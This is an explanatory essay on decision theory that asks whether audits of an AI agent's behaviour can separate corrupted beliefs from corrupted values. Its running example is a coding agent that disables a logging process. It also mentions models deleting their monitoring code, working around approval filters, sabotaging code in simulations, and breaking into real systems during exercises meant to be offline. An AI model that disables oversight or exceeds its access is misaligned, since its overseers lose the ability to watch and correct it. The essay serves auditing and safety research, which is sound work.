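# Can observed behaviour tell corrupted beliefs apart from corrupted values in AI agents?

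## Beliefs, values and what an auditor can observe

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's choices fit together with its beliefs and desires. On the standard account, an agent weighs how much it wants each possible result by how likely it thinks that result is, and takes the option with the best total. An agent can therefore make a harmful choice because it is wrong about its situation or because it wants the wrong things. This distinction now matters in practice for AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that run commands, edit files and carry out long tasks with little supervision. When such an agent does harm, its auditors often start with little more than a record of what it did, and have to infer the cause from it.

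Suppose a coding agent comes across a logging process (a background program that records what happens on a machine) and can disable it. Disabling it helps if the process is faulty, but destroys a record that people rely on if the process is working.

| | Process is faulty | Process is working |
|---|---|---|
| Disable it | +10 | −20 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the table shows the values the developers meant the agent to have, and the agent's evidence supports a probability of 0.2 that the process is faulty. The reference agent, which is the agent as its developers intended it, has exactly those values and that probability. Its expected value for disabling the process is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14, which is worse than 0, so it leaves the process alone. A second agent has the same values but believes the process is faulty with probability 0.8. Its expected value for disabling is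 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = +4, so it disables the process. With these values, the break-even probability is two thirds.

An auditor who finds a working log switched off sees only the action, not the beliefs and values that led to it. The second agent has the values its developers wanted but is misinformed. An agent that cared too little about the log could have run the same command.

The remedy depends on whether the agent's beliefs or its values were corrupted. The Alignment Forum post *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* discusses a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused and was only trying to make the system faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. A model that meant to escape monitoring would work around the filter, so the developer would need stronger and more expensive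 safeguards. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, make the same distinction after watching frontier models sabotage code and assist fraud in simulated workplaces. However, the arithmetic of the logging case suggests that any agent that expects +4 from disabling the process has some reason to get round a filter, whether the +4 comes from its beliefs or its values. The approval step can also correct a misinformed agent. Once a user tells it that the process works, it should assign a lower probability to a fault and have less reason to disable the process.

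### The vocabulary of choice

A *state* is a way the world might be that matters to the choice and that the agent may be unsure of. Here there are two, "faulty" and "working". An *act* is an option, described by the *outcome* it gives in each state: disabling gives "faulty process removed" in one and "working log lost" in the other. A *probability* measures how confident the agent is that a state holds, and a *utility* measures how much it values an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act f is the sum, over all states s, of the probability of the state times the utility of what the act yields there:

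U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

Utilities carry more information than a ranking does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, where two sets of utilities rank the outcomes in the same order but lead to opposite choices. Similarly, in the logging case, changing −20 to −2 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but at a probability of 0.2 it raises the total for disabling from −14 to +0.4. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so doubling every utility and adding 5 leaves every comparison between acts unchanged. The table therefore means only that, relative to leaving things alone, losing a working log is twice as bad as removing a faulty process is good.

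An agent *prefers* one act to another when it ranks the first higher. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), while the "revealed preference" view popular among economists treats it as only a pattern or disposition of choice. An auditor who can observe only behaviour has to use the economists' sense of preference.

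The calculations above derive a choice from beliefs and values. An auditor needs to infer beliefs and values from choices, and the classical tool for that is a *representation theorem*, which proves that choices obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility for some probability function and some utility function. Leonard Savage published the best-known one in 1954. His axioms require, among other things, that the agent can rank any two acts, that its rankings are transitive (if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C), and that states in which two acts give the same outcome make no difference to which of the two it prefers. If preferences satisfy all the axioms, exactly one probability function fits them, along with one utility function up to the choice of zero and unit, provided that a given outcome has the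 same utility in every state. Choices alone cannot confirm that assumption, and without it many different pairs of beliefs and values fit equally well, as Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*.

Savage's theorem also requires far more data than any audit yields. It needs preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that yields "faulty process removed" in the state where the process works. The theorem also shows only how an agent's preferences can be described, so an agent might satisfy all the axioms even though the derived numbers differ from its actual beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concedes this, but suggests that the best explanation of such orderly preferences would still be that the numbers match the agent's actual beliefs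 and desires. That inference is shakier for a language model than for a person, since a model may not have coherent, human-like motives. One workable response, which *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* adopts for motivations, is to count as a motivation any simple factor that helps explain what a model does across many contexts. "Belief" can be understood in the same modest sense.

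Econometricians would call the auditor's problem one of identification. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, call two structures observationally equivalent when they imply the same distribution of observable data. A quantity is *identified* when it has the same value in all observationally equivalent structures. Whether it is identified therefore depends on what counts as data and on what the investigator assumes. The data and assumptions may also narrow down a quantity without determining it exactly. Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, call the range of values that rem
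 possible the "identified set".

An auditor's conclusions from a single act depend heavily on what the auditor assumes. Suppose the auditor sees the agent disable the process once and assumes that it chose the act with the higher expected utility. If the auditor also assumes the values in the table, the agent's probability of "faulty" must be at least two thirds. If the auditor instead assumes the probability of 0.2, the agent must value removing a faulty process at least four times as much as it minds losing a working one. Without one of these further assumptions, the auditor learns almost nothing about the agent's beliefs or values from the act.

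### Two corruptions, and some other ways to go wrong

An agent has a *corrupted belief* if its probabilities differ from the reference agent's but its values are the same, and a *corrupted value* if its utilities differ but its beliefs are the same. The agent that puts the chance of a fault at 0.8 has a corrupted belief. An agent that keeps the probability at 0.2 but assigns a utility of −2 to losing a working log has a corrupted value, and so does one that assigns +10 to disabling in both states because it wants no record kept. These are pure cases, and a real agent can have both kinds of corruption at once.

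A bad result is not evidence of corrupted beliefs or corrupted values. If the reference agent leaves the process alone and the process is faulty, the agent misses a gain of 10, but it still made a good decision given the information it had. Helzner (2026) makes the general point in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that an outcome depends on how the uncertainty resolves, which the decision-maker cannot control.

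Bad planning is a separate fault, in which an agent has the right beliefs and values but fails to pick the act they favour. It might never consider leaving the process alone, make an arithmetic mistake, or look only one command ahead when it needed to look five. Helzner's paper offers a way to quantify part of this fault. In its model, the chance that an agent picks an act is proportional to e raised to the power α × U, where U is the act's expected utility and α is the agent's sensitivity. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows without limit, its chance of picking the best act approaches 1. An agent with the reference agent's beliefs and values but a sensitivity of only 0.1 would disable the logging process about one time in five. An auditor who saw one of those runs might wrongly suspect a poisoned belief or a hidden goal.

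Lack of skill affects the result after the agent has made its choice. For example, an agent may decide to leave the process alone and then kill it with a mistyped command. The distinction between lack of skill and false belief is not sharp, because an agent that misunderstands what a command does could equally well be described as having a false belief about it.

Safety researchers draw a similar but slightly different distinction, between mistakes and misalignment. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) count some harmful acts as misalignment even when training has taught the model to "honestly believe" that they are good.

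### Six kinds of evidence

Whether behaviour can separate a corrupted belief from a corrupted value has no single answer, because it depends on what the auditor may look at. The possibilities run, roughly, from weakest to strongest:

1. **A few actions.** The auditor has a log of what the agent did, perhaps from one incident. As the single act of disabling showed, this yields loose bounds at best, and only after the auditor has assumed half of the answer.
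2. **All choices over a fixed set of options.** The auditor reruns the agent with different stakes until its whole ranking of the options is known. Hold the gain from removing a faulty process at 10 and raise the loss from disabling a working one. The misinformed agent goes on disabling until that loss reaches 40, whereas the reference agent stops at 2.5. The switching point gives away the probability, so long as the auditor already knows the utilities.
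3. **Choices after new information.** The auditor shows the agent a health check on the process and watches whether it changes course. A pass that is sixteen times likelier from a working process than from a faulty one should bring a probability of 0.8 down to 0.2, at which point the misinformed agent stops.
4. **Choices where the agent influences the state.** Decision theorists call this *moral hazard*. If the agent can spend effort on maintenance that makes a fault less likely, the effort it is willing to spend depends on how much better or worse off it counts itself in one state than in the other. Choices about a state that it cannot affect leave that open.
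5. **What the agent says.** This covers the probabilities and goals it states when asked, and its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts or answers.
6. **Its internals and training data.** The auditor can inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training has set), its activations (the values it computes as it runs) and the material it learned from.

Decision theorists disagree about which of these are legitimate. The tradition that runs from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti to Savage sought to infer beliefs from choices alone, and its strict form excludes verbal reports. Within that tradition, Jacques Drèze and Aldo Rustichini hold that probabilities can be separated from state-dependent utilities only where the decision-maker can influence the states. Baccelli argues that, under certain assumptions, such influence may be sufficient but is not necessary.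 Robert Nau abandons choices altogether and treats an agent's own unsubstantiated report as the only thing that can reveal its true probabilities.

People who study language models have mostly not limited themselves to observing choices, since they can also ask a model questions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave models medical cases and asked them to diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. A model that often rules illness out might assign illness a low probability, or might give little weight to missing it, and its choices alone don't show which. The study therefore asked separately for the probability of illness, and used the answer to infer the relative weight the model was giving to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The same method would seem to settle the logging case. An auditor would ask the agent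 how likely a fault is, and suspect its beliefs if it answered 0.8 or its values if it answered 0.2.

That works only if the agent bases its choice on the probability it states. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes testing whether the agent's action carries any information about the true state beyond what the stated probability provides. It should carry none. Suppose an agent says 0.2 in a hundred cases, and the process turns out to be faulty more often when the agent chose to disable it than when the agent did not. Then the agent is acting on something that its stated probability leaves out, and an auditor who uses 0.2 in the calculation will get the agent's values wrong.

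In 2026 Anthropic revised its diagnosis of an incident involving its Claude models after gathering more evidence. Several of the models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. On July 30 Anthropic reported that the models appeared to have believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this diagnosis of false belief largely on the models' statements in their chains of thought. Anthropic then reran the models from points inside the transcripts with the evidence edited, and examined their activations. When it made it clearer to one model, Claude Mythos 5, that it was not in a simulation, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic changed its diagnosis to biased reasoning and recklessness, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims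 about what Claude believed from Claude's statements alone.

Anthropic could do all this because it owns the models, but most auditors are not in that position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sorts access into black-box (sending inputs and reading outputs), gray-box (partial views such as the chain of thought), white-box (weights and activations) and "outside-the-box", which includes training data and internal documents. Third parties often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator or response team that arrives after the incident. If such investigators can query the model, they can still vary the stakes, supply new facts and ask it questions. But they cannot inspect its weights or activations, and that can determine what they find. *Audits Need Access,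 Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an exercise in which researchers asked auditors to find an objective hidden in a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, but the team that could only query the model did not.

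## Why the same choices fit many pairs of beliefs and values

An auditor with black-box access and no practical limits could rerun an agent until it was clear which of any two acts the agent preferred. The auditor could then use Savage's theorem to work out the agent's probabilities, but only by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, an agent with corrupted beliefs and an agent with corrupted values can make the same choices whatever options the auditor offers them.

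### From bets to probabilities

*On rereading Savage* (2021) outlines the history of two older ideas that Savage drew on. Ramsey and de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event by the odds at which the person would bet on it. Someone who will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains gives rain a probability of 0.3. This definition assumes that money measures value. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern instead took probabilities as known and derived a person's utilities from their choices among gambles. Savage wanted to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone.

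Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, uses seven postulates, usually numbered P1 to P7. The first two are the requirements that the agent can rank all acts consistently and that states in which two acts agree make no difference to the choice between them. P3 and P4 are the ones that bear on beliefs:

- **P3.** If the agent prefers one outcome to another, it also prefers to receive the first rather than the second in any particular event, whatever it gets otherwise. The postulate exempts *null* events, which are those whose results never affect the agent's preferences.
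- **P4.** If the agent would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, it keeps that preference when the prize changes.

The other three are more technical. P5 requires the agent to prefer at least one outcome to another. P6 requires that the states can be divided finely enough that changing the outcome on any one piece never overturns a strict preference. P7 extends the theory to acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

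If an agent prefers a bet that pays $10 if it rains to one that pays $10 if it snows, Savage infers that it thinks rain is more likely. P4 ensures that this preference would be the same if the prize were $1,000. P6 then lets him turn this ranking of events into numerical probabilities by comparing each event with collections of many small, almost equally likely pieces. Given these probabilities, he can treat acts as gambles with known odds and derive utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

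P6 requires infinitely many states, so the theorem does not strictly apply to a case with only two, such as the logging process. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann published a version in 1963 that does. Its acts resemble bets on a horse race in which the prize is a spin of a roulette wheel. The agent knows the odds of the wheel but is not given the odds of the race, which stands for the uncertain state. The usual modern form of the theorem assumes that the agent ranks all acts consistently, and that mixing two acts with the same third act in the same proportions does not change which of the two it prefers. A continuity axiom rules out outcomes so good or bad that no odds could compensate for them. A counterpart of P3 requires the agent to rank spins of the wheel in the same way whichever horse has won.

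These axioms imply that the agent ranks acts by a sum with one term for each state:

U(f) = Σ aᵢ · u(f(sᵢ))

Here u is a single utility function and each aᵢ is a coefficient, positive unless the state is null. Dividing each coefficient by their total makes them add up to 1, and the theorem then treats them as the agent's probabilities. This last step is questionable because a large coefficient on the state "faulty" could mean that the agent thinks a fault is likely, or that it cares a great deal about what happens if there is one.

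### The cancelling factor

A few lines of algebra show how far the two readings can come apart. Take an agent with probabilities pᵢ and a utility u that is the same in every state. Choose any other probabilities qᵢ, provided that no state has a probability of zero under either set. Now give each state its own utility function, vᵢ(x) = (pᵢ / qᵢ) · u(x). For every act f,

Σ qᵢ · vᵢ(f(sᵢ)) = Σ qᵢ · (pᵢ / qᵢ) · u(f(sᵢ)) = Σ pᵢ · u(f(sᵢ))

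The q's cancel in each state, so every act keeps the same expected value. The two descriptions therefore yield the same preferences, which satisfy Savage's axioms under both. The new utility is *state-dependent*, meaning that it can give the same outcome different values in different states. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that, because q can be chosen freely, one could describe every agent who obeys Savage's axioms as thinking all the states equally likely, even though the agents behave differently.

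The misinformed agent has the developers' values but puts the chance of a fault at 0.8. If the q's are the reference agent's probabilities, 0.2 for "faulty" and 0.8 for "working", the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 if the process is faulty and 0.2 / 0.8 = ¼ if it is working. Applying these multipliers to the developers' values produces a third agent, the *reweighted agent*. It correctly puts the chance of a fault at 0.2, but values disabling the process at +40 if it is faulty and −5 if it is working. The table below adds two milder options, with their values on the developers' scale.

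| Act | Developers' values (faulty / working) | Reference agent | Misinformed agent | Reweighted agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable it | +10 / −20 | −14 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = +4 | 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 5 = +4 |
| Restart it | +6 / −2 | −0.4 | 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = +4.4 | 0.2 × 24 − 0.8 × 0.5 = +4.4 |
| Pause it | +2 / −4 | −2.8 | 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = +0.8 | 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1 = +0.8 |
| Leave it alone | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

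The misinformed agent has a corrupted belief and the reweighted agent has a corrupted value, but they make the same choices among any acts defined on these two states. Offered all four options, both restart the process, while the reference agent leaves it alone.

Varying the stakes does not distinguish the two agents. The misinformed agent stops disabling the process once the loss from disabling a working one reaches 40 on the developers' scale. The reweighted agent gives any loss in that state only a quarter of its weight, so it stops at the same point, where 0.2 × 40 = 0.8 × (40 / 4). An auditor who inferred a probability of 0.8 from that switching point would be wrong about the reweighted agent.

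The reweighted agent is easy to describe in ordinary terms. It knows that the process is probably fine, but it cares too much about clearing faults and too little about keeping records. Training that penalised missed faults heavily and lost logs lightly could plausibly push a model towards these values. An auditor may still have good reasons to think one agent more likely than the other, but those reasons have to come from knowledge of how the agent was built or what it was told, because the two agents make the same choices.

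The construction works for any corrupted belief, as long as the reference agent gives every state some probability. It gives an agent that has the reference agent's beliefs and corrupted values, and makes the same choices as the agent with the corrupted belief. The auditor can also add a constant to all the utilities in one state without changing any preference, because every act's total rises by the same amount. The auditor therefore cannot tell from choices of this kind whether the agent would rather the process were faulty or working.

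### One bettor and two currencies

State-dependent utility can arise even from the choice of currency. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) showed that the "unique" probability in such theorems is unique only relative to a decision about which outcomes count as constant. The paper's example has three states, in which a dollar is worth 100, 125 and 150 yen respectively.

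Suppose an investor values each extra dollar equally in every state. The investor is indifferent between getting $1 if the rate is 100, $1 if it is 125 and $1 if it is 150. An observer who assumes a dollar has constant value concludes that the investor gives each state a probability of 1/3.

A second observer uses yen. The same investor is indifferent between 100 yen in the first state, 125 in the second and 150 in the third, since each is worth a dollar where it is paid. If the observer assumes that a yen has constant value, the investor's probabilities have to satisfy

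100 · P₁ = 125 · P₂ = 150 · P₃

and add up to 1.

| Yen per dollar | Value of one yen, in cents | Probability elicited in dollars | Probability elicited in yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.3333 | 0.4054 |
| 125 | 0.80 | 0.3333 | 0.3243 |
| 150 | 0.67 | 0.3333 | 0.2703 |

The investor is coherent and has not changed their mind between the two sets of bets. The yen bets favour the state in which a yen buys most. Each observer can fit all of the investor's preferences, with bets in either currency, by converting one currency into the other inside the utility function. But they cannot both be right that their own currency has a constant value, because the exchange rate changes from state to state. Both could be wrong if the investor lives in a third country, where dollars and yen may each buy more in some states than in others.

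An auditor who used bets to measure an AI agent's beliefs would have to make a similar decision about the prize. For instance, a coding agent might value extra computing time more if the process is faulty, because it would then have repairs to make. Bets with computing time as the prize would make the agent's probability of a fault look higher than it is.

### What the axioms rule out

P3 and P4 are meant to stop an agent's tastes from varying with the state, but they exclude only some kinds of variation. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, distinguishes these kinds using a case that Aumann put to Savage. Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. A decision theorist offers him bets on the result to find out how likely he thinks success is. If she lives, each dollar is worth one unit of utility to him. If she dies, the value of money to him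 depends on how he reacts.

In one version he would become cautious if she died, so that x dollars would be worth only √x to him, rather than the x they would be worth if she lived. Suppose he gives the operation an even chance of success, and compares a bet on its failure with a bet on some event that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if it succeeds. For a $100 prize, the bet on failure is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 and the other bet is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. For a $9 prize, the bet on failure is worth 1.5 and the other 0.9. His preference between the bets reverses when the prize shrinks, which violates P4. In another version he would want less money rather than more if she died. This violates P3, because he would still prefer more money overall if he thought success likely enough.

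In a further version, failure would leave him downhearted, and every dollar would then be worth half as much to him. His choices then satisfy all of Savage's postulates. He always prefers more money to less, and he never switches bets when the prize changes. But a bet on success is worth twice as much to him as the same bet on failure, so Savage's method gives probabilities of 2/3 for success and 1/3 for failure, although he thinks the two are equally likely.

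The postulates can detect a change in the order of outcomes from one state to another, or in the relative sizes of the gaps between them. In the downhearted case, every gap shrinks by the same factor, so the order and the proportions stay the same. The husband has the same *within-state ranking* whether his wife lives or dies, but the *across-state weight* differs. This weight is how much a gain or loss in one state counts against a gain or loss in another, apart from how likely the states are. The reweighted agent differs from the reference agent in the same way.

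A theorist can rule out differences in weight only by assuming that an act yielding the same outcome in every state also yields the same utility in every state. Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, calls this assumption a convention. The axioms do not imply it, and no choice among Savage's acts could refute it. Karni grants that an agent may have beliefs that a probability function describes, and may maximise expected utility. Even then, we cannot test from the agent's choices whether Savage's probabilities are that agent's beliefs.

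Baccelli is unconvinced that decision theorists could defend the convention as the simplest description of the data, because simplicity is a good reason to keep an idealisation that a theory needs, and economists elsewhere manage without this one. Models of health insurance, for example, routinely let the value of money depend on whether a person is ill. The simple description is harmless if an economist only wants to predict choices among a fixed set of acts, since every alternative yields the same predictions. But the choice of description matters to an auditor who has to decide whether to correct an agent's information or retrain its values, because the alternatives call for different remedies.

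### Attempts to repair the inference

In *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, Aumann (1987) put the problem to Savage, who replied by redescribing the outcomes. On this view, Mr Smith faces "$50 and my wife is alive" in one state and "$50 and my wife is dead" in the other, rather than "$50" in both. Once the description of an outcome includes everything Mr Smith cares about, there is no longer any reason for its value to vary between states.

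The logging example already describes its outcomes this way, as "faulty process removed" and "working log lost". Describing them this way does not distinguish the two agents. It only stops the reweighted agent's utility from looking state-dependent, because that agent values the first outcome at +40 and the second at −5, and each can occur in only one state.

Savage's method could separate the misinformed agent from the reweighted agent only by using the impossible acts that his theorem requires. Suppose an auditor could ask each agent whether it would rather have "faulty process removed" if the process is faulty, or the same outcome if it works. The misinformed agent would choose the faulty state, since 0.8 × 10 = 8 is more than 0.2 × 10 = 2. If the reweighted agent valued the outcome at 40 in both states, it would choose the working state, since 0.8 × 40 = 32 is more than 0.2 × 40 = 8.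 But if it valued the outcome at only 2.5 in the working state, where the outcome is impossible, its totals would be 8 and 2, the same as the misinformed agent's. To tell the agents apart, the auditor would again need to assume that values do not depend on the state.

Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, object to such acts with the example of a traveller who reaches the airport and finds the flight cancelled. Savage's theory requires an act that yields "arrived by plane", or something of equal value, even in the state where no plane flies. Gaifman and Liu prove that if the theory only has to handle acts with finitely many outcomes, it needs just two constant acts, one of which the agent prefers to the other. This removes most of the impossible acts, but the theorist still has to pick two outcomes and assume that their values are constant,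 and the dollar and yen observers disagreed about that assumption. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory avoids impossible acts by assigning both probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, though it has an ambiguity of its own.

Ramsey used a different device, the *ethically neutral* proposition, whose truth or falsity does not matter to the agent in itself. An example might be that a coin lands heads. If the agent also does not mind which of two prizes goes with heads and which with tails, Ramsey assigns heads a probability of ½ and uses it to measure the agent's values and other beliefs.

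As Baccelli shows, this too assumes what it is meant to establish. An agent may have no preference between heads and tails when nothing is at stake and still care more about prizes that come with heads. For example, it could assign heads a probability of 1/3 and tails 2/3, with all its utilities multiplied by 3/2 if the coin lands heads and by 3/4 if it lands tails. Since 1/3 × 3/2 and 2/3 × 3/4 both equal ½, the agent is still indifferent to swapping the prizes between heads and tails.

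Adding a fair coin would not separate the agent's beliefs from its values, even if the agent valued prizes equally however the coin landed. An auditor could use the coin to offer the logging agent gambles that pay out only if the process is faulty, and so learn how the agent compares outcomes in that state. The auditor could do the same for the working state. But a gamble that spans both states would still reveal only the combined effect of their probabilities and their weights. Anscombe and Aumann's theory already includes a device with known odds, a roulette wheel, and the same rescaling works there.

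The statistician Morris DeGroot instead treated an agent's judgements of which events are more likely as data, rather than deriving probabilities from its choices. This distinguishes the logging agents. If the auditor knows that an agent's probability of a fault is 0.2, the agent's choices imply that it values disabling a faulty process at +40 and disabling a working one at −5, on the scale used here. But as with any stated probability, the auditor has to trust that the agent acts on it. Other remedies use only preferences but extend them to hypothetical choices or to states that the agent can influence.

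### What choices do fix

The rescaling multiplies all the utilities within a state by the same positive number, so it does not change how the agent compares outcomes in that state. If the process is working, both the misinformed and the reweighted agent regard disabling it as ten times as bad as restarting it. Baccelli points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that an agent's choices therefore leave its probabilities almost entirely undetermined but, for states that are not null, determine nearly everything that decision theorists usually want from a utility function.

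Some corrupted values therefore do show up in choices. The agent that wants no record kept values disabling the process at +10 in both states. If it were offered a script that checks the process and disables it only if it is working, it would run the script rather than leave the process alone. An agent with the developers' values would never prefer to run the script, whatever it believed about the process, because the script can only do harm. A corrupted value can be mistaken for a corrupted belief only if it amounts to multiplying all the gains and losses in each state by a positive factor for that state. For example, an agent that cares a tenth as much about everything that happens when the process works could be mistaken for one that overestimates the chance of a fault. If it cared less about losing the log but as much as before about a restart, the changed proportions within that state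 would show that its values were corrupted.

An agent's choices can also show that a state is null, meaning that nothing that happens in it affects those choices, but they don't show why. Suppose an agent disables the process however much damage this would do if the process were working, and none of its other choices depend on what happens in that case. The agent may be certain that the process is faulty, or it may think that the process is probably working and not care what happens if it is. Similarly, Mr Smith might be so devastated by his wife's death that money would mean nothing to him. He gives the operation an even chance of failing, but Savage's method assigns failure a probability of zero. Baccelli calls a state *cognitively null* if the agent considers it impossible and *conatively null* if the agent is indifferent to everything that could happen in it. Choices support a secure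 inference about a state's probability only when the state is not null, in which case the agent must give it a probability above zero.

An agent's choices determine the product of a state's probability and the difference in utility between two outcomes in that state, up to a single scale shared by all states. For both the misinformed and the reweighted agent, the faulty state contributes +8 to the value of disabling the process rather than leaving it alone, and the working state contributes −4. With enough choices, an auditor could establish that the possible benefit counts exactly twice as much as the possible loss in the agent's decision, but not whether the +8 is 0.8 × 10 or 0.2 × 40.

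## A second ambiguity in Jeffrey's decision theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory does not need Savage's impossible acts. An agent's preferences still don't fully determine its probabilities, though for a different reason, and sometimes they don't even determine which of two events the agent considers more likely.

### Desirability as news

Jeffrey treats acts, states and outcomes as *propositions*, which are statements that may be true or false. Examples are the state "the process is faulty", the act "the agent disables the process" and the outcome "the agent disables a faulty process". The agent assigns each proposition a probability and a *desirability*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Jeffrey thought of desirability as news value, meaning how pleased or disappointed the agent would be to learn that the proposition is true. An act is a proposition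 that the agent can make true.

If A and B cannot both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by their probabilities:

D(A or B) = [P(A) · D(A) + P(B) · D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

"The agent disables the process" can be true when the process is faulty or when it is working. The reference agent's desirability for disabling it is therefore the probability-weighted average of the two cases, 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14, as before. If the agent became more confident of a fault, this figure would rise even though its values had not changed.

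Beliefs affect every desirability in this way. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, takes one of Savage's examples of an outcome, a refreshing swim with friends. A swimmer might get cramp and might then drown, so the value of the swim depends on how likely these events are. Jeffrey's theory assumes that every proposition can be divided further, so it has no final outcomes whose values are independent of belief.

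In Jeffrey's theory, propositions combine only through "or", "and" and "not", and they keep the probabilities the agent already gives them. Broome explains that the agent therefore doesn't have to consider Savage's impossible acts, but the theorist has less data from which to infer probabilities.

Since acts have probabilities too, an agent can treat its own act as evidence. Suppose two selfish twins who think alike must each decide whether to be nice or nasty. Each does better by being nasty, whatever the other does. But being nice is evidence that the other twin will also be nice, so Jeffrey's rule ranks being nice higher. Critics say this confuses evidence with causation. Broome accepts that the theory may give bad advice about what to do, but defends it as an account of which propositions it would be better to find true. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) still applies Jeffrey's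 theory to agents that refine their own values, partly because the theory can represent an agent's uncertainty about its own acts.

### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformation

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory, and *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) explains what it means for decision theorists. The theorem requires the agent's preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous, and to satisfy two further axioms. One of these, *averaging*, requires that if A and B are mutually exclusive, "A or B" never ranks above both or below both.

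The other axiom, *impartiality*, concerns a test of whether two propositions are equally likely. Suppose A, B and C are mutually exclusive. A and B both have a desirability of 0, but their probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3. C has a probability of 0.1 and a desirability of 10. The test combines each of A and B with C and compares the results. "A or C" has a desirability of 5, while "B or C" has only 2.5, because B is more likely than A and so its desirability of 0 gets more weight in the average. If A and B were equally likely, the two combinations would be equally desirable. Impartiality requires the test to have the same result whichever C the theorist uses, provided that C differs in desirability from A and B. Jeffrey's defence, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that "the axiom is there because we need it".

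If an agent's preferences satisfy all these axioms, some probability P and desirability D represent them. But so does any other pair of the form

P′(A) = P(A) · (c · D(A) + d)

D′(A) = (a · D(A) + b) / (c · D(A) + d)

where a, b, c and d are constants that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc is greater than 0, which keeps the ranking from reversing.
- c · D(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that is certain to be true. This gives T a new probability of 1.
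- c · D(A) + d is greater than 0 for every proposition A in the ranking, so that every new probability is positive.

Bolker also proved the converse, that every pair representing the preferences has this form.

To see why the ranking survives, take two propositions with desirabilities x and y. The difference between their new desirabilities is

(ad − bc)(x − y) / [(cx + d)(cy + d)]

The conditions make everything in this expression positive except perhaps x − y, so the new difference always has the same sign as the old one. The averaging rule also holds, because the new probabilities still add up across exclusive propositions, and so do the products of new probability and new desirability. If c is 0, the probabilities stay the same and only the zero and unit of desirability can change. If c is positive, the transformation moves probability from bad news to good news.

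### An event that becomes the likelier one

Suppose a coding agent will learn tonight whether a backup has succeeded. In the table's first description, success has probability 0.4 and desirability +1.5, and failure has probability 0.6 and desirability −1. The probability-weighted average desirability is 0, the value Jeffrey usually assigns to a certainty, because learning something already certain provides no news. Setting a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 0.5 gives the second description.

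| | Multiplier, 0.5 · D + 1 | Probability, before → after | Desirability, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup succeeds | 1.75 | 0.4 → 0.7 | +1.5 → +0.857 |
| Backup fails | 0.5 | 0.6 → 0.3 | −1 → −2 |

Every comparison between propositions stays the same, including that success is better news than failure. But the agent in the first description expects the backup to fail, while the agent in the second expects it to succeed and minds failure more. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.4, the second agent is overconfident.

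In this example, the agent's preferences don't reveal even which event it thinks is more likely, so an auditor can't avoid the ambiguity by asking only for that comparison instead of exact probabilities. This doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on the infinite sets of propositions that Bolker's theorem requires, two probability functions that rank all propositions in the same order must be identical. So whenever two different probability functions fit an agent's preferences, they rank at least one pair of propositions differently.

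The size of the ambiguity depends on how good and how bad the agent thinks things could be. Setting c = 0.5 is allowed only if every proposition has a desirability above −2, including specific ones such as "the backup fails and nobody notices for a month". If desirabilities run from −2 to +3 without reaching either limit, c can be anything from −1/3 to 1/2, and the probability of success can be anything from 0.2 to 0.7. If they run from −20 to +30 instead, c must lie between −1/30 and 1/20, and the probability of success must lie between 0.38 and 0.43.

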